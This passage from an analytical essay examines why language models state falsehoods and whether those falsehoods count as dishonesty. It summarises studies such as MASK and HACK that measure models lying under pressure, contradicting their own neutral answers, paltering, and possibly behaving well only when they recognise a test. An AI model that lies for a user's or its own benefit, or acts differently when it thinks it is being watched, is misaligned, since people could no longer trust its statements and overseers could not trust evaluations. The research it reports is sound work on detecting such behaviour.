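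An edit can also make an error harder to diagnose. Suppose a developer edits a model to name Keane as the museum's director. The model now answers "Joseph Keane" and gives his correct birth year, 1971, when asked for it separately. But when asked what year the director was born, it still answers 1964, Brandt's birth year. This looks like a failure to combine two facts under the premise test, although it began as an inherited error.

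Putting the correct fact in the prompt may work better than changing the model's weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in the original RippleEdits study, methods that changed the weights scored below 50% on related facts, and methods that used the prompt did better. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but someone has to supply the correction each time.

### Misreasoning: checking the steps

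Misreasoning needs a different remedy, because the model already has the right premises. It can be told to write out the steps before answering, which prevented many of the snowballing errors in GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Alansari and Luqman conclude that such methods help with mathematics and logic but may not help when knowledge is missing or wrong. They also note that self-correction can still leave errors.

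*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) argues that a model without outside sources can only recombine what it has stored, however long it reasons. If it can't say "I don't know", it may distort a known fact to meet the question's requirements. But reasoning can also help the model recall stored facts that it otherwise misses, as it often did in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

A tool can replace a step that a model does unreliably. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a model incorrectly added two numbers from a document. A calculator would have added them correctly. But the calculator wouldn't help if the document's numbers were wrong, and its precise result might make the false answer more convincing.

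### Can general improvements make diagnosis unnecessary?

The strongest evidence for skipping diagnosis is that a better model can make fewer errors of several kinds at once. In Wu and colleagues' tests of 24 models, those with fewer knowledge errors also tended to make fewer reasoning errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had lower error rates than Llama 3 8B in all four categories. For reasoning, its rate was 20%, compared with 54% for Llama 3 8B.

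OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports similarly broad gains. On three tests that required detailed answers about people, places and concepts, GPT-5 with thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the earlier model o3, whether or not the models could browse the web. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled, the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%. The average number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the model did not reduce errors mainly by writing less. An AI model judged the claims, and its judgements agreed with people's 75% of the time.

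However, o3 could already think and browse, so switching on thinking and search doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively for current information and to make fewer errors when relying on its own knowledge, in effect using separate remedies for different sources of error. The gain was also uneven, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the rate of wrong answers without web access fell only from 46% to 40%.

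Kim and colleagues' results also partly support a routine fix. Outside knowledge corrected more semantic illusions and confabulations than the other approaches did, so a user who only wants a correct answer can reasonably turn on search and thinking without knowing what went wrong. Kim and colleagues still recommend rewording the question first, because this takes little effort and may make outside knowledge unnecessary.

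A developer has more reason to diagnose the cause, because permanent changes can do more damage. Retraining or editing a model to fix a bad search result would leave the search broken and could introduce errors into facts the model had right. But the diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose between repairs. A search that returns the museum's current staff page can correct Brandt's name whether the model's information was outdated or wrong from the start. The difference matters if the developer plans to retrain, because adding newer text may replace an old fact but leave a widely copied mistake in place.

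## Does the cause of a falsehood settle whether the model was dishonest?

A developer can fix a false answer without deciding whether the model was dishonest. Whether it was dishonest depends on what it believed, if it believed anything. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system *truthful* if what it states is true, *undeluded* if what it believes is true, and *honest* if it states only what it believes.

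Suppose Joseph Keane directs the Harwick Museum, but a model has learned from a mistaken newspaper article that Anna Brandt does. If the model answers "Anna Brandt" when asked who the director is, it is honest but not truthful. It would be dishonest to answer "Joseph Keane" only because the user seems to want that name, even though the answer is true.

Evans and colleagues propose penalising *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. They think rules for AI should not rest on honesty alone, because beliefs are hard to check and a developer could satisfy an honesty rule by training a system to believe a convenient falsehood. The test for negligence depends on what information the system had, not on why it made the statement, so a model can be at fault for a false answer without having lied.

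### What would count as a belief?

A model can be honest or dishonest only if it has something like beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a pattern in a model's hidden states should meet to count as belief-like. A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** on settled facts that the model should know, the pattern mostly marks true statements as true.
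- **Coherence:** the pattern survives rewording and respects logic. A model that accepts "Keane directs the museum" should reject "Keane does not direct the museum".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the pattern works across subjects, from museums to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on the pattern to produce its output, so altering the pattern changes the output.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found how a model represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined the probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. When the test included sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found something that only coincided with truth in the original examples. There is also some evidence that models don't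 represent truth the same way in every kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false could differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model has no real knowledge, since its underlying task is only to predict what comes next in a sequence. On this view, a model can be neither honest nor dishonest, whatever caused the falsehood. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because this helps them reproduce. Similarly, a model may predict text about museums better if it represents who runs them.

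This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that talking about a model's beliefs would not be very useful if no pattern meets their conditions. Researchers who test honesty usually rely on a weaker, behavioural standard. They treat an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different answer.

### How the definitions apply to each cause

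Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty forbids stating anything the model doesn't believe. A narrower rule forbids only statements that contradict a belief. Both rules give the same result for most causes of false answers, but only the first counts fabrication as dishonest.

| Cause | What the model probably takes to be true | Does it state something it doesn't believe? | Does it contradict a belief? |
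|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | The wrong answer | No | No |
| Stale knowledge | The old answer | No | No |
| Misreasoning | The wrong conclusion | Usually not | Usually not |
| Retrieval failure | What it read in the document | Usually not | Usually not |
| Fabrication | No particular answer | Yes | No |

Inherited errors are the clearest case of sincere falsehoods. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on planted falsehoods usually defended those claims when challenged, as one would expect if the models treated them as true.

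A stale answer can be sincere and still negligent. If the prompt contains today's date and the model's training text ended two years ago, the model has enough information to warn that a museum it is asked about may have a new director. When a system repeats an error from a page it retrieved, Evans and colleagues would not penalise it if it had good reason to trust the page. Otherwise, they would hold the developer or the person directing the system responsible.

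Misreasoning is normally sincere too, but snowballing is less clear. GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is not prime and cited a factor to support this, but it rejected that factor when asked about it separately. It may have had no view about the factor while writing, or it may have contradicted the view it had.

Fabrication breaks the first rule, because the model states a name without believing that the person is the director. It doesn't break the second, because the model has no belief for the name to contradict. So even when the cause is certain, whether the model was dishonest depends on the definition used.

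### When the model could have given the right answer

The hardest case is a wrong answer from a model that has the right one stored. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call such errors "dishonest", meaning the answer doesn't match the model's internal knowledge. They cite Evans and colleagues for the distinction between honesty and truthfulness. But the six-answer test in *HACK* doesn't show what the model took to be true when it gave the wrong answer.

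Where the model was uncertain of its wrong answer, Simhi and colleagues attribute the error to a failure to bring out the stored fact, which suggests a lapse rather than dishonesty. Someone who blanks on a colleague's name and says the wrong one isn't being dishonest either. Errors made with high certainty are harder to explain as hesitation, but they don't fit the label "dishonest" any better. If anything, a model's certainty in a wrong answer suggests that it took the answer to be true at the time.

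Changing the model's incentives can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. A lie should become more common when the prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, and the falsehood should serve that reason. A mistake should still occur when the prompt asks only for the truth.

*HACK* makes a comparison of this kind between prompts that told the model to be accurate and prompts that told a story about a student who needs only half marks to pass a hard test. Under the accuracy prompts, models got 4.0–11.9% of the questions wrong despite having shown that they could answer them. Under the story prompts, they got 4.2–13.9% wrong. For any one model and set of questions, the gap was between 0.25 and 2.65 percentage points. Even if the lower stakes explained the whole gap, they would account for less than a quarter of the error rate under the story prompts.

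Simhi and colleagues also compared two kinds of prompt on the same model. Of the questions the model got wrong under at least one kind, it got only 29–47% wrong under both. Both results are more consistent with lapses triggered by wording than with lies. However, the student story is a weak test of whether a model will lie, because it gives the model little to gain from any particular falsehood.

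### Asking for the belief separately

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a stronger test. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two indirect questions added if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. An AI judge identifies what each reply commits the model to, and a program compares these commitments. On 150 examples, the outcome matched human labels 86.4% of the time.

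In the museum case, a model has lied by this measure if it answers "Keane" to the neutral questions but names Brandt in a fundraising letter. A model that names Brandt every time is inaccurate but honest. One that gives a different name each time has no belief, so the test doesn't count its answer as a lie. The test excludes most fabrications for this reason.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Accuracy and honesty can therefore move in opposite directions, which a test of only one would miss.

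These rates are far above the 4–14% that Simhi and colleagues found for models with little or no reason to answer wrongly. Pressure probably explains much of the lying that MASK detects, although the two studies used different models and questions. A better comparison would give the same models equally elaborate prompts with no reason to deceive, and count how often they still contradicted their neutral answers.

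Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied after removing the pressure, for example by taking it out of its assigned role. Its answers matched the test's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled clearly honest or clearly lying. This supports the labels, but a model can recognise that an earlier statement was false without having recognised it at the time.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states towards honesty raised its share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. Missing knowledge can't explain the answers that steering corrected, but lapses might, because steering also corrected some of the errors in *HACK*.

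### Is a pressured falsehood an assertion?

MASK's definition of lying requires an intent to mislead, but Ren and colleagues built that intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer. Some prompts directly ask for a falsehood. According to Scale Labs, which helped develop the test, 15–25% of the prompts in most categories are direct requests, as are about half of the disinformation prompts. A model that writes a false article on request may be following an instruction without intending to mislead anyone, even if the article could mislead its readers.

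AI graders differ on what counts as asserting a claim. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automated detector on MASK examples in which a user asks the model to continue a draft containing a false claim. In 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms, the original judge had labeled the model as making no commitment either way. In one, the draft stated that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter, and the detector treated the model's extension of that claim as an assertion of it.

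Newer models have scored much better on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But progress is uneven, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a test of seven newer models. Most followed the old pattern. Two were much more honest than their training computation would predict and were also among the most accurate, so greater capability evidently doesn't have to make a model less honest.

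The usual MASK score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. *smarter models lie less*, a forum post, objects to this scoring and warns that a capable model may recognise a fictional scenario and behave well only because the scenario is fictional. A fall in the rate of lies could therefore reflect more honesty, more evasion or better recognition of tests.

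### Misstating confidence

Fabrications need a different measure, because the model has no stable belief that its answer could contradict. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) define epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them. A model that states a guess as if it were established fails this standard, even if it has no belief about the answer.

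They put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026, with written reasoning and search switched off. There were 750 questions of each type.

| Type of question | Why the model should hold back |
|---|---|
| Made-up people, places, works and so on | There is no true answer |
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | The model could not have learned the answer |
| Real but very obscure facts | The model probably can't access the answer |
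| Questions about a document with one value blacked out | The answer is missing from the document |

In the *Epistemic Honesty Quotient*, 30% of the score comes from how often a model declines a question or qualifies its answer, 45% from how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and 25% from how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives an unqualified answer.

The results ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. An inability to read the documents doesn't explain the differences. When the researchers restored the missing values, the models answered 99.2% of those questions correctly, and none made more than five mistakes.

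Holding back and being well calibrated are different skills. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or qualified its answer to 86% of the questions but scored only 0.58 for confidence, while GPT-5.4-mini did so on 28% and scored 0.63. Skill with one type of question also may not carry over to another. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on made-up subjects and first on blacked-out documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on made-up subjects and eleventh on blacked-out documents.

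The exact scores are uncertain. The researchers used fixed rules to classify the answers, and when people checked 560 answers, they found that the rules had put the rate of holding back about 14 percentage points too low. Scores based on the human labels changed the order somewhat but kept the same four Claude models at the top. Holding back is also the right response to most of the benchmark's questions, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on the first two scores.

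The quotient measures overstatement, not insincerity. A confident biography of a made-up scientist is a fabrication that misrepresents how much information the model has, while a confident wrong answer about an obscure river may be an inherited error that the model has no reason to doubt. Both lower the score equally because the test doesn't establish what the model believes.

### Lying or bullshit?

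The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from *bullshitters*, who don't care whether what they say is true. In a 2024 paper, "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's false answers better than "hallucination" does, because a hallucination is a faulty perception and ChatGPT isn't trying to perceive anything. They call mere indifference to truth "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for speakers who also try to mislead people about what they are doing. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

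DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which fits fabrication well. It stated each date with equal confidence, although at most one could have been true, and nothing suggests that it was hiding the real date.

Evans and colleagues deliberately blur Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. They doubt that researchers can identify beliefs in current systems, so they define an AI "lie" as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. If the situation varied, such statements would change with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts, which makes them closer to bullshit than to lying by Frankfurt's standard.

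*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, introduced a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between how likely the model internally rates a claim to be true and whether it asserts that claim. A model that always asserts what it believes scores 0 (a correlation of 1), but so does one that always asserts the opposite (a correlation of −1), because a consistent liar's assertions still depend on its beliefs. If assertions and beliefs are unrelated, the index is 1.

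They found that tuning on human feedback made models more indifferent in this sense. Asking models to reason step by step also increased some forms of bullshit, including empty rhetoric and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). These results agree with DeVilling's argument, which Şenol and colleagues cite, that tuning on human feedback produces a "polite liar" by rewarding answers that seem sincere over answers backed by good evidence.

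The main reply to Hicks and colleagues, which Herrmann and Levinstein also give to Shanahan, is that training that doesn't aim at truth can still produce a model that tracks it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin, which we wouldn't expect from a model wholly indifferent to truth. Frankfurt's term "bullshit" therefore suits particular answers better than it suits a whole model, and it doesn't suit inherited or stale answers, which follow what the model has stored.

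Incentives can also change how indifferent a model is to the truth. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of SimpleQA's questions until people instructed it to guess. Its refusals had signalled that it lacked the answers, so much of the indifference in its guesses came from the instructions.
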